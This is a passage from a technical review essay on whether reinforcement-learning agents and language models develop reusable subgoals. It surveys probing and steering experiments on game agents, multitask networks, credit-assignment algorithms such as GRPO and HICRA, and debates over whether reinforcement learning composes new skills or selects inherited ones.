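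The decoders may instead have picked up forecasts that the agent never used to choose its actions. The decoders also predicted when the enemy would destroy one of the team's own buildings, which the agent was presumably trying to prevent. Some of the information could just describe the current state of the game, since five characters walking towards a tower are likely to attack it. Raiman and colleagues compared hidden states from different stages of training, but they did not compare hidden states with the raw game data, or alter the hidden states to see whether the agent changed its target.

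### Plans that control behaviour

Researchers have altered the plans inside agents that play Sokoban. These agents use a three-layer recurrent network that runs three times before each move. They learn from reward and are not given a model of how the puzzle works.

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is guided by them when it acts. To test the last condition, they designed 200 puzzles in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short one. The researchers then added to the agent's activations the directions that their probes used to read the plan. They added the direction for "never" on the squares of the short route and the direction for the first move at the start of the long route.

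When they did this in the last layer, the agent solved 98.8% of the walking puzzles and 80.6% of the box puzzles by the long route. Random directions of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases. Steering a box from the first layer worked only 56.2% of the time.

Bush and colleagues also tested the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. As the plans became easier to decode, the agent became better at using extra time before its first move to solve more puzzles.

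*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) used standard difficult puzzles instead of specially designed ones. Its probe for the direction a box would move predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Changing what the probe read made the box go in the chosen direction 49.3% of the time. Changes that would push a box into an obvious dead end often failed. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked.

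They also trained probes to identify the next box the agent would move and the next target it would fill, which are closer to what are ordinarily called subgoals. The probes scored 74.2 and 54.3 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy (the F1 score), but changing the information they read affected the agent's actions in only 5.5% and 4.6% of cases. The agent's memory contained information about the next target, but the agent may not have used it to choose moves. This illustrates why decoding is weak evidence in a case such as OpenAI Five.

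Some of these low scores may be partly due to the probes. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) found that probes gave weight to parts of the network that were merely correlated with the plan. Changing the parts that directly represented the agent's own movements succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe. The probes for the next box and target may have had a similar problem.

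The network stores its plans in what Taufeeque and colleagues call path channels. Each is a grid with one number for each square, and a high number means that a box or the agent should move in a particular direction from that square. The researchers identified 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step reduced the rate of solved puzzles by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of them still reduced the rate by 41.3%.

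The network builds a path by extending it a few squares at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. If the path runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase it, which lets another path form. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other. The agent thus works out a new path for each puzzle using the same weights. The researchers found similar mechanisms in four other separately trained networks.

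This is a reusable subroutine in a flat agent, but the architecture helped create it. A convolutional network applies the same weights to every square of the board, so whatever it learned in one corner necessarily carried over to the others. Developers also gave the agent a reward of 1 for each box it placed on a target, so they supplied that subgoal by hand.

Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent had also developed a habit nobody supplied. It sometimes walked in a loop without touching a box, although each step reduced its reward by 0.1. Most of these loops began in the first five steps of a puzzle, and the agent's plan improved faster during them than at comparable moments. When the researchers made the agent wait for six steps before it started, about 75% of its early loops disappeared. They also trained agents with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, and these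 agents replaced many of the loops with standing still. The loops gave the agent time to plan before it made a push it could not undo.

The agent learned to gain time to plan, which is useful in many puzzles, even though the immediate reward discouraged it. This is one of the clearest examples of a recurring subgoal arising from flat training, although it comes from a single game.

### Computations that several tasks share

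Networks trained on several tasks provide a better test of sharing. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained recurrent networks on 15 tasks of the kind neuroscientists give to people and animals. In one task, the network receives a direction, remembers it during a delay, and then responds in the same direction. In another, it responds in the opposite direction. A separate input indicates which task to perform.

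The researchers looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that stay the same as long as the input does. A ring of fixed points can store a direction, because each position on the ring stands for a different direction. To check whether two tasks used the same ring, the researchers changed the task input from one task's code to the other's in 20 small steps. The ring moved smoothly and never broke up, which suggests that the network used a single ring for both tasks. The researchers call such a reusable pattern a dynamical motif.

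They then switched off groups of units. Disabling the group responsible for delayed responses harmed only the tasks with a delayed response, and disabling the group for opposite responses left tasks with ordinary responses largely intact. The motifs therefore affected behaviour, and each motif supported several tasks.

The networks could also combine motifs to learn a new task. The researchers trained a network on one task that required responding in the opposite direction and another that required memory. They froze all its existing weights and trained only the input code for a third task that required both. The network learned this task about as quickly and as well as a network trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks that had never learned to respond in the opposite direction took much longer, and those with no earlier training learned very slowly or failed.

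Driscoll and colleagues expected that small networks might share motifs because they lacked room for separate ones. But when the researchers trained networks nearly ten times larger and removed the random noise, the networks still shared motifs, so limited capacity cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers suspect that the networks learned the shared structure of the tasks, and that gradient descent may also have contributed. The advantage in training data could also explain the sharing, since it does not depend on a network's capacity.

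How much the tasks shared motifs depended on how similar they were. The networks tended to develop separate motifs for the few tasks that required unusual computations, such as comparing two stimuli and responding only if they matched. Calling the motifs subgoals is a stretch, because a motif such as remembering a direction is a computation inside the network, while a subgoal such as holding a key is a state of the world that an agent brings about. The researchers also trained these networks on the correct outputs, without any reward.

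### Subgoals learned by predicting experts

Kobayashi and colleagues tested the prediction argument directly, with networks that learned to imitate experts moving between coloured places. Their grid world was a 7 × 7 board with eight coloured squares and four walls, which changed position in every episode. With the colours numbered from 0 to 7, each subgoal was to visit a particular pair in order: 0 then 1, 2 then 3, 4 then 5, or 6 then 7. The 16 training courses each had three of these subgoals, and the test course had six: 0–1, 2–3, 4–5, 6–7, 0–1 and 2–3. In the training courses, no pair was followed by the pair that came after it in the test.

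The other environment used a simulated four-legged robot, known as the ant, on a smaller board with four colours. The network had to control eight joints, and each subgoal was to reach one colour. Training courses had three colours and the test course had four, and again every transition between colours in the test course was new. In both environments, visiting the wrong colour could end the episode.

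The researchers trained a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, on the grid and a different type of sequence model on the ant. The networks learned to predict the expert's next action and, in most cases, its next observation. On the grid, a linear probe identified the current subgoal about 30% of the time in the early layers and about 50% from the middle onwards, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four pairs. The probe also assigned a higher probability to the correct subgoal as the expert moved, as expected from the corridor example. Some of the remaining errors probably occurred before the expert's movements revealed where it was going.

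Each of the subgoal controllers described earlier consists of a matrix U, which adjusts the network's activations, *e*, near its middle layer:

e ← e + Ue

These controllers worked on the test courses, but the researchers needed subgoal labels to train them.

The second network that they added, which they call a metacontroller, learned to produce such matrices without labels. It represents each matrix by a short code, *z*, and a switching unit determines when to replace the code:

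z ← β × new code + (1 − β) × old code

The metacontroller keeps its current code when β is close to 0 and switches to a new one when β is close to 1. It learned to improve the original network's predictions of the expert's actions, with a penalty on the amount of information in the codes. During training, it had access to the whole course, including the expert's later actions.

The switching unit learned to stay near 0 for most of the course and jump to 1 when the expert moved on to a new subgoal. It detected these changes almost perfectly, although nobody had marked them. The metacontroller in effect learned a termination rule, which an option also needs.

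This worked only when the researchers froze the original network (the base model). When they trained it together with the metacontroller, the metacontroller usually switched once at the very start and then kept the same code throughout, much like an option-learning agent that uses one option for a whole episode. This was probably because the metacontroller had access to the entire course in advance, so it could describe all of it in a single code, which the base model then learned to follow. In the ant's case, the structure disappeared even though the base model had already finished its original training. The contrast between frozen and joint training is good evidence that learning to predict the next action had divided behaviour into subgoals before the metacontroller was added.

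The codes were less reliable than the timing. The researchers took codes that had been active when the ant reached a certain colour and used them in other situations. Switching to such a code partway through an episode increased the ant's success in reaching that colour from 23% to 36%, and from 10% to 24% for a transition that never occurred in training.

### Why ordinary reinforcement learning failed to recombine them

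Kobayashi and colleagues also trained the base models with ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the probability of each action separately. They used a version of GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models. The model attempts a task several times, and GRPO reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. The agent received a reward of 1 for completing the whole course and 0 otherwise, and its observations did not include the order of the colours.

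Before this training, the base model completed the test course in about one in a million attempts. If every attempt in a group scores 0, none is above average and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. The agents failed to learn the course within a million episodes. They mostly repeated sequences from the training data and did not try new combinations of subgoals.

Reinforcement learning succeeded when the researchers applied it to the metacontroller's codes. Choosing codes instead of individual movements makes learning easier. An agent that picks at random from four subgoals, and always reaches the one it picks, will choose the right sequence of six once in every 4⁶ = 4,096 attempts on average. When it succeeds, it also has only a few choices to credit instead of dozens of small movements. A version that chose a new code at every step began with a fairly high success rate but failed to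 improve, so holding a code for long enough was essential for learning.

These results support both sides of the debate about hierarchy. Flat training produced subgoals that could be recombined, but further flat training almost never recombined them.

Both halves of the result depend heavily on the experiment's design. The researchers built the tasks from subgoals and used data from experts who pursued them, so the networks had unusually clear subgoals to find. Human text and recordings of software use are much messier. Ordinary reinforcement learning may also have failed partly because the networks imitated the experts well. No expert ever went from the pair 0–1 to 2–3, so an accurate predictor should give that transition a very low probability.

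Frontier language models, by contrast, learn from data with far more varied combinations of steps, and users usually tell them what to do. Developers can also reward partial progress. Any of these could raise the initial success rate well above one in a million, which would give ordinary reinforcement learning some successes to learn from. Kobayashi and colleagues advise caution because their setting was so controlled, and leave larger models to future work.

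The table below applies the four tests for an implicit subgoal to these systems.

| System | Decoding | Intervention | Reuse | Recombination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | Yes, 30 to 90 seconds ahead | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sokoban agents | Yes | Strong for box movements, weak for the next box or target | Across puzzles, with help from the architecture | Partial: new paths in new puzzles, but only one game |
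| Networks trained on 15 tasks | Yes, by locating fixed points | Yes, by disabling units | Yes, across similar tasks | Yes, after training a new task input |
| Networks that imitate experts on coloured courses | Partial, at about 50% accuracy | Yes | Yes, across courses | Yes with an upper level, almost never without one |

The evidence for reuse is stronger than the evidence that flat agents recombine subgoals on their own. The Sokoban agents come closest to doing so, since they assemble a new plan for each puzzle without outside help, but they have trouble with puzzles larger than those in training. After Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the last part of the network so that it could handle larger boards, it solved 64 of 484 puzzles that were bigger in both dimensions. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues got an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 puzzle, but they had to multiply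 the weights that extend its paths by 1.4.

### Related evidence from language models

Researchers have started to apply similar methods to language models. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) examines models that can reason in writing before deciding whether to call a tool. The decision could often be predicted from the model's activations before the model had written any reasoning. Changing the activations reversed the decision in several models and benchmarks, and the reasoning that followed often justified the new choice.

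This is relevant to recurring subgoals because tool calls are one of the main ways an agent gathers information. The tendency to call a tool passes the decoding and intervention tests. But a tool call is a single action, and a model can decide to make one without representing the information it hopes to obtain. Reversing that decision is therefore much weaker evidence than getting a model to pursue familiar subgoals in a new order.

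Common steering methods add the same direction to a model's activations at every step. *Internalizing LLM Reasoning via Discovery and Replay of Latent Actions* (2026) argues that this works poorly for longer reasoning with several phases, because each phase may need a different adjustment, and proposes adjustments that depend on the model's current state. The argument fits the finding that the imitation networks needed a different matrix for each leg of a course. Phases of reasoning may still differ from subgoals, since a model can move from recalling an idea to checking it without reaching any particular result.

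Some evidence also suggests that reward can strengthen planning in language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes work by Wang and colleagues in which reinforcement learning first consolidated low-level procedures and then shifted towards high-level planning. But language models are trained on a vast number of human plans before reinforcement learning begins, so reward may be selecting steps that the models learned from text.

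## The case that language models take their subgoals from human text

Much of the text used to pretrain language models describes how people solve problems. A repair manual explains how to find a fault before replacing a part, and a programmer on a forum may advise others to check the log file first. A model that learns to predict such text also learns the steps. Reinforcement learning may then only select the useful steps and schedule them. On this view, agents repeat the same subgoals because the people who wrote the text did, so the repetition is not evidence that the agents discovered the subgoals on their own.

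### How reward selects among existing behaviours

The view has some mathematical support, because common reinforcement learning algorithms reweight what a model already does. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, describe an update as a push towards this target:

π*(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) × exp(A / β)

Here π(a | s) is the current probability of action *a* in state *s*, and A is the action's advantage, or how much better it is than the average action. β sets how strongly the advantage affects the target, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose a model starts 1% of its solutions by looking for a simpler subproblem. If this start has an advantage of 1, all others have an advantage of 0, and β is 0.2, the target multiplies its weight by exp(5), or about 148. Its share rises to about 60%. A start with a probability of 0 would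 stay at 0, whatever its advantage.

Language models give almost every continuation some tiny probability, but in practice reward can reinforce only behaviours that a model already produces occasionally.

However, a model uses the same weights for all its actions, so training on one problem changes what it does on others. Suppose a hard problem requires a sequence of five particular steps, and the model takes each one 10% of the time. It completes the sequence once in 100,000 attempts on average. If training on easier problems raises each step to 50%, the model completes the sequence once in 32 attempts, even if it was never rewarded for the whole sequence. Researchers disagree about whether to call this selection or a new skill.

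### Strategic phrases in mathematical reasoning

Wang and colleagues studied eight models that solve mathematical problems, some of which also accept images. They divide a model's output into planning tokens, which direct the solution ("let's try a different approach"), and execution tokens, such as the arithmetic that follows. They find the planning tokens in three steps:

1. They extract phrases of three to five words from a large collection of successful solutions.
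2. They convert each phrase into numbers that represent its meaning, and cluster phrases with similar meanings.
3. For each cluster, they count the solutions that contain at least one of its phrases, and keep the 20% of clusters with the highest counts.

They call the phrases in these clusters strategic grams. Randomly discarding 30% of them left the main trends unchanged.

Strategic grams recur across solutions by definition, because the last step selects for frequency. That step also lets in common expressions that have little to do with planning. The published list includes "break it down into manageable steps" and "let's backtrack", but also "so", "okay" and "we know". Even a real planning phrase is not a subgoal, since a model can write "the first step is" without achieving anything. The informative result is therefore how the use of these phrases changes during training.

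The researchers measured the variety of strategic grams by their entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

In this formula, *p* is each phrase's share of uses. A model that uses four phrases equally often has an entropy of 2 bits. If it uses one of them 85% of the time and the other three 5% each, the entropy is about 0.85 bits.

Training often had two overlapping phases. At first, the models quickly became more confident in their execution tokens. Then they used more varied strategic grams, and their solutions became longer and more accurate. The calculations that followed a given strategic gram stayed about as varied as before. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the causes of failed solutions. Planning and strategy errors fell more than other errors.

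In four of the eight models, the first phase was brief or absent. A base version of Llama 3.1 got stuck in that phase. It became more confident in its calculations but did not diversify its strategies, and its accuracy stagnated and then fell. Another Llama model, which had first learned to imitate the written reasoning of a DeepSeek model, diversified from the beginning. This fits the inheritance view, since the text a model had imitated seems to have affected what the model could learn through reinforcement learning.

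But Wang and colleagues did not vary the pretraining data, so their claim that the models inherited this hierarchy from human solutions is an interpretation. The rise in variety also suggests that reward made rare strategies more common, since we might expect a process that only selects successful strategies to narrow a model's range.

### HICRA

Wang and colleagues used their findings to modify GRPO, the algorithm that failed to recombine subgoals in the experiments of Kobayashi and colleagues. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) calls this a crude approximation that becomes less informative as tasks get longer. If an agent makes one wrong tool call on its third turn and the task fails, dozens of correct later actions receive the same penalty as the mistake.

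The modified algorithm, Hierarchy-Aware Credit Assignment (HICRA), starts with the same advantage as GRPO, which is the attempt's reward minus the average for its group. It then changes the advantage for planning tokens only:

A′ = A + α|A|

The researchers set α to 0.2. Suppose a model attempts a problem four times and succeeds once. The average reward is 0.25, so every token in the successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75, and every token in the failed attempts has −0.25. HICRA raises these to 0.9 and −0.2 for planning tokens, so training reinforces those tokens more after a success and penalizes them less after a failure.

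The table shows the percentage of problems solved on AIME 2024, a difficult American competition, and MATH500, a broader set of problems.

| Model | Test | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | HICRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | AIME 2024 | 9.4 | 24.9 | 31.0 |
| | MATH500 | 63.8 | 83.0 | 89.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 63.4 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| | MATH500 | 94.6 | 96.2 | 97.2 |
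| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | AIME 2024 | 3.5 | 16.3 | 18.8 |
| | MATH500 | 55.6 | 77.6 | 80.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 4.2 | 8.9 | 8.3 |
| | MATH500 | 50.2 | 53.0 | 54.8 |

HICRA usually did better than GRPO on Qwen models, but its results on Llama were mixed. It is also unclear how much of the gain depends on singling out planning. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which other researchers trained from Qwen2.5-7B without HICRA, scored the same as the HICRA model on four of six tests.

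HICRA also reinforces planning phrases that make no difference to the result. If a phrase appears once in each of the four attempts above, its advantages under GRPO sum to 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0. Under HICRA, they sum to 0.9 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.3, so the model learns to use the phrase more. Some of the planning language in these models may therefore come from the algorithm's design.

### Four reasoning habits

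A stronger test of inheritance is to change what a model has imitated and then apply the same reinforcement learning. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues did this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), using Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

The researchers trained two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Both started with low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. The researchers then looked for four habits in the models' written reasoning:

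- verification, or checking intermediate results
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that is failing
- subgoal setting, or breaking a problem into manageable steps
- backward chaining, or working back from the target

Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before reinforcement learning began.

The researchers next used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate Countdown solutions that displayed chosen habits, then primed Llama by briefly fine-tuning it on them. After priming that included backtracking, Llama improved at least as much as Qwen under reinforcement learning. It did just as well when every priming solution was wrong, as long as the solutions displayed the habits. Priming with meaningless filler of the same length left its score at about 30% to 35%, so longer answers alone did not explain the gain.

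This is good evidence that imitation can supply habits that reward can then strengthen. When the priming data contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining. Subgoal setting persisted when the data paired it with backtracking alone. An agent can therefore lose a habit it inherited, and whether it does may depend on which other habits are available.

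Gandhi and colleagues also tested text from outside the game and found that the four habits were infrequent even in collections of mathematical web pages. They then made two sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one from pages that displayed the habits and one from pages that mostly did not, and had a larger Qwen model rewrite both in the same format. Llama matched Qwen under reinforcement learning after further pretraining on the first set, but improved little after further pretraining on the second. The difference came from the content of the text, although a language model had rewritten the human text.

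### Skills that base models already have

If reinforcement learning only selects and schedules steps, a base model, which has only been pretrained, should already be able to carry out the steps that a model trained to reason uses. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tested this by building hybrids of the two models.

The researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that finds recurring patterns in another network's activations, on each reasoning model's written solutions. It sorted the sentences into 5 to 15 categories by their role in the reasoning. The researchers had in mind operations such as setting a subgoal and verifying a result. For each category, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards that behaviour when added to its activations.

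In the hybrid, the base model writes the solution while the reasoning model runs alongside it. Where the two predict the same next token, the hybrid uses it. Where they disagree, the autoencoder identifies the reasoning model's current category, and the hybrid adds the matching vector to the base model. The researchers then calculated how much of the difference in accuracy this closed:

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

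For the largest model trained by reinforcement learning, accuracy on MATH500 was 61.1% for the base model, 81.8% for the hybrid and 95.8% for the reasoning model. The hybrid recovered about 60% of the gap between the base and reasoning models (20.7 of 34.7 percentage points).

Recovery averaged about 76% across three tests of four models trained by reinforcement learning, and the hybrids added vectors at only 5% to 12% of tokens. Recovery averaged 11% for four distilled models, which had learned by imitating a stronger model's solutions. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones. Choosing the right step mattered, since using a random category cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28% in the two models they checked.

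This evidence is weaker than the average suggests. The two larger models trained by reinforcement learning recovered only about 50% to 60% of the gap on the two harder tests. The reasoning model also helped at every stage, because its predictions shaped the vectors and determined where to add them. The experiment shows that, at least in mathematics, a base model can carry out many of the steps when a reasoning model determines the timing, but it could not do so unaided. The low figure for distilled models may partly reflect a failure to find the right vectors.

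### Comparing models by repeated sampling

Researchers have tried to settle the dispute by giving the base model many attempts at each problem. If it eventually solves everything that the trained model solves, reinforcement learning may only have made existing solutions more likely. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives the standard measure, pass@k, which is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, averaged over all problems:

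pass@k = average of [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ]

Here *p* is the model's chance of solving a given problem in one attempt. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance on each of two problems, while the trained model has a 90% chance on one and no chance on the other. With one attempt, the base model averages 2% and the trained model 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model's average rises to about 99%, but the trained model's cannot exceed 50%.

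Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models with few attempts, but that the base models overtook them with many. This held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematical test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. The base models also assigned reasonable probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models, whereas distillation can give a model new reasoning.

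One problem with using this measure to decide the matter is that a model can succeed by guessing. If there are 30 possible answers, 128 random guesses will include the right one about 99% of the time. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes such a task, on which a base model reached a perfect score after 8,192 attempts. Yue and colleagues anticipated this and read the solutions to some of the hardest problems that each model could solve. On 24 of 25 such problems from one test, the base model had produced at least one valid line of reasoning. Guessing is also much less likely to work in programming, where the answer has to pass a series of tests.

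An average score can also hide new abilities. If a model learned to solve ten new problems in training but lost the ability to solve twenty others, its score would fall despite the gains.

The result also depends on how many attempts researchers sample. A behaviour that appears once in a million attempts, as success on the new coloured courses did in Kobayashi and colleagues' experiments, has only a 0.1% chance of appearing in 1,024 attempts. It would almost certainly appear with enough attempts, but a subgoal that an agent pursues once in a million tasks has no practical use. The measure does not determine how rare a behaviour must be to count as absent.

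Yuan and colleagues argue, in a post about experiments described below, that the gap closes only on tasks where the base model already does well. The pattern may also differ for agents. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) compares base and trained agents on questions that require comparisons, with different limits on rounds of tool use. At the largest number of attempts, the trained agent was ahead at every limit, by 24% to 6% with no tool use but only 86% to 82% with five rounds.

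### Evidence that reinforcement learning composes new skills

A clearer test is to teach a model separate skills and see whether reward leads it to combine them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using functions that transform strings of letters. For example, if *f* reverses a string and *g* doubles each letter, then g(f(abc)) is "ccbbaa". They first taught a model the individual functions, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined them.

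The model learned to apply combinations that were not in its training data, including some with more than two functions. The ability also transferred to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic skills. Training the model to predict the next token on the same data produced none of these results.

Reinforcement learning on the separate functions did not teach the model to combine them. This matters to developers who want to train skills separately. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) notes that smaller tasks may make it easier to design rewards and check answers, but that it remains unclear whether models can later combine the resulting skills.

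*Composition-RL* (2026) tests problems in which the answer to one part is needed for the next. Models trained on two-part problems did better on three-part problems than models trained on the original, separate problems. The reward depends only on the final answer, but it implicitly rewards finding the intermediate answer too, so an intermediate result can become worth reaching without any pseudo-reward.

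By contrast, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found that none of their models developed a new strategy during reinforcement learning. They used arithmetic problems with unfamiliar symbols for the numbers, and taught versions of a small Qwen model to work forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or both. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forwards-only model solved 58% of them and the backwards-only model solved 51%. The model taught both strategies solved 96%, because it learned which one suited which problem.

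The researchers then trained models on chains of three to five problems. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to these longer chains if the earlier examples had included chains of two. Without chains of two in the examples, it produced no improvement, although the model could solve the individual problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this result conflicts with the string experiments. One possible explanation is that their model almost never completed a chain at first, so it would have received almost no rewards to learn from.

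### Reusable steps without human text

The strongest evidence against the view that language models take all their subgoals from human text comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), in which Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe pretrained a small transformer without any human text. Its training data came from an artificial grammar with rules for lengthening and shortening strings. With the rules ae → c and bc → a, for example, the string "bae" shortens first to "bc" and then to "a". The pretraining data contained chains of randomly chosen moves, each applying one rule.

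The researchers then rewarded the model for reducing a long string to the correct symbol within 256 tokens. The harder problems were too long to solve within this limit one rule at a time. The model learned to combine rules into single moves, which the researchers call macros, such as going directly from "bae" to "a". Macros started to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered single-rule moves by about round 12,500. By the end, most of the macros were ones the model had used earlier in training.

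At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It had built a collection of reusable subroutines without an upper-level policy or a set of options.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also explain why reward worked better than imitating successful attempts. A successful attempt may contain an invalid move that happened to do no harm, and a model that imitates the attempt learns that move too. GRPO compares successes with failures, and its push towards a given move is proportional to:

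share of successes that contain the move − share of failures that contain it

If an invalid move appears in one of two successes and five of six failures, the difference in rates is 1/2 − 5/6 = −1/3, so GRPO discourages the move, whereas imitation would reinforce it.

Pretraining still affected how macros developed. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared two pretraining datasets with about the same number of shortening moves, but in one dataset these moves followed each other less often. The model trained on that dataset did not develop macros in the same way. The researchers conclude that pretraining supplies ingredients and short sequences, which reinforcement learning assembles into procedures.

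The researchers found a similar result when they trained Qwen3-4B, a language model pretrained on human text, to simplify logical circuits whose operations had unfamiliar names. The model learned shortcuts that the researchers had not demonstrated, and it applied one of them correctly in seven of nine circuits although no training problem had required it. Because of Qwen's pretraining, this experiment rules out inheritance from human text less firmly than the one with the artificial grammar.

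These macros are closer to subroutines than to subgoals, since each one skips an intermediate result instead of aiming for it. The token limit also put unusually strong pressure on the model to compress its work. The experiment shows that reward can combine smaller steps into reusable behaviour, but not that agents learn to look for files or obtain access this way.

### Experiments that could separate the two views

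Both views predict that agents will repeat useful steps, so finding more repetition would not show which view is correct. To test them, researchers need to change which subgoals a model could have learned from human text.

Training from scratch removes the influence of human text most completely. The Sokoban agents described earlier learned to gain time for planning without any human text. Yuan and colleagues similarly point to AlphaZero, which started from scratch and learned to beat human experts at Go. But an untrained network that produces random tokens would almost never repair a website, so it could not learn most tasks that frontier agents perform from reward alone. Larger versions of the artificial grammar experiment would be more practical.

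Another approach is to remove the relevant text from pretraining. Gandhi and colleagues came close with their two sets of web pages, but Llama had already been pretrained normally. Their experiment therefore reduced the model's further exposure to the habits without removing what it had learned before.

A full test could focus on one habit, such as making a backup before editing a file. Researchers would remove every description and example of the habit from one model's pretraining data, and the same amount of unrelated text from a second model's. Both models would then receive the same reinforcement learning on tasks where backups are useful. If the filtered model learned to make backups about as quickly as the other, this would be strong evidence that models can discover the habit through reinforcement learning. If it never did, inheritance from human text would be the better explanation.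 Filtering would be hard because a model could learn much the same habit from advice about photocopying a passport. The researchers would therefore need to check how often the filtered model made backups before reinforcement learning began.

Researchers could also invent a useful step that nobody has written about. In a simulated computer system, for example, every locked folder might open only after the agent renamed a certain unrelated file. An agent that learned to rename that file first in each new task would have acquired a recurring subgoal through reward. It might still have found the trick by trying things methodically, a habit it could have learned from people.

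## Whether explicit hierarchy pays in large systems

In June 2018, OpenAI announced that an early version of OpenAI Five had started to beat amateur teams at Dota 2. Its researchers wrote that they, like most of their field, had expected such long games to require a fundamental advance such as hierarchical reinforcement learning. They now thought people had underrated existing algorithms, at least when run at sufficient scale and with a reasonable way of exploring. Scale and exploration therefore both matter when judging whether explicit hierarchy is worth adding.

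### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

OpenAI Five made about 20,000 moves in a game, whereas a chess game usually ends before move 40. Its developers kept the agent flat, with no level that chose subgoals, and gave distant rewards more weight by raising the discount factor from 0.998 to 0.9997 during training. At 7.5 moves a second, a reward loses half its value over 46 seconds with a factor of 0.998 and over about five minutes with 0.9997. The agent also played the equivalent of 180 years of games against itself every day.

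The developers still supplied a lot of structure by hand. They wrote the lists of items each character would buy and gave rewards for intermediate results such as wealth and kills. They also assigned characters to parts of the map at the start of each training game and penalized them for leaving too early, which made them explore consistently for a while. In an earlier one-on-one version, rewarding only wins made training about ten times slower, and the resulting agent reached a skill rating of 70, compared with 90 for the best version.

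Flat training also produced at least one useful habit without a specific reward for it. Dota players often walk in front of their own side's foot soldiers to slow them down. The developers used a special reward to teach the one-on-one agent to do this, but a two-against-two agent that a team member left training over a holiday learned it without one.

OpenAI's announcement included no hierarchical agent for comparison. The result shows that a flat agent can master a long game, but a hierarchical one might have learned it with less experience.

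Researchers disagree about how to classify AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II. Raiman and colleagues describe it as working without temporal structure, while Klissarov and colleagues cite it as a system that benefited from human-defined structure. Both descriptions could be right, because engineers can give an agent a human plan to follow without giving it an upper level that learns to select subgoals. AlphaStar is therefore weak evidence for either side.

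### How much of the benefit is exploration

Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) later tested OpenAI's remark about exploration more carefully. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, they separated several advantages that researchers had attributed to hierarchy. In their four tasks, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk round a U-shaped corridor, push an obstacle aside, or push a small block to a target in one of two settings. Hierarchical agents did well, while flat agents made almost no progress in 10 million steps.

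In the best hierarchical agent, an upper level chose a nearby location every ten steps, and a lower level received a pseudo-reward for approaching it. The researchers separately varied how long the agent kept each location while exploring and the length of the stretches used to train the upper level. Training on stretches longer than one step was crucial in two tasks, but lengthening them further brought no consistent gain. Keeping each location for longer while exploring tended to help in three tasks. Even an agent that chose a new location at every step did much better than a flat one, so how long each subgoal lasted could not explain the whole difference.

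They then trained a flat agent that took 30% of its data from the hierarchical agent's experience and updated its values using three steps of reward at a time. It matched the hierarchical agent on three tasks and did slightly worse in the corridor. Flat agents that used several steps of reward but learned only from their own experience still failed. A flat agent could therefore learn the right behaviour from good examples but could not find those examples on its own.

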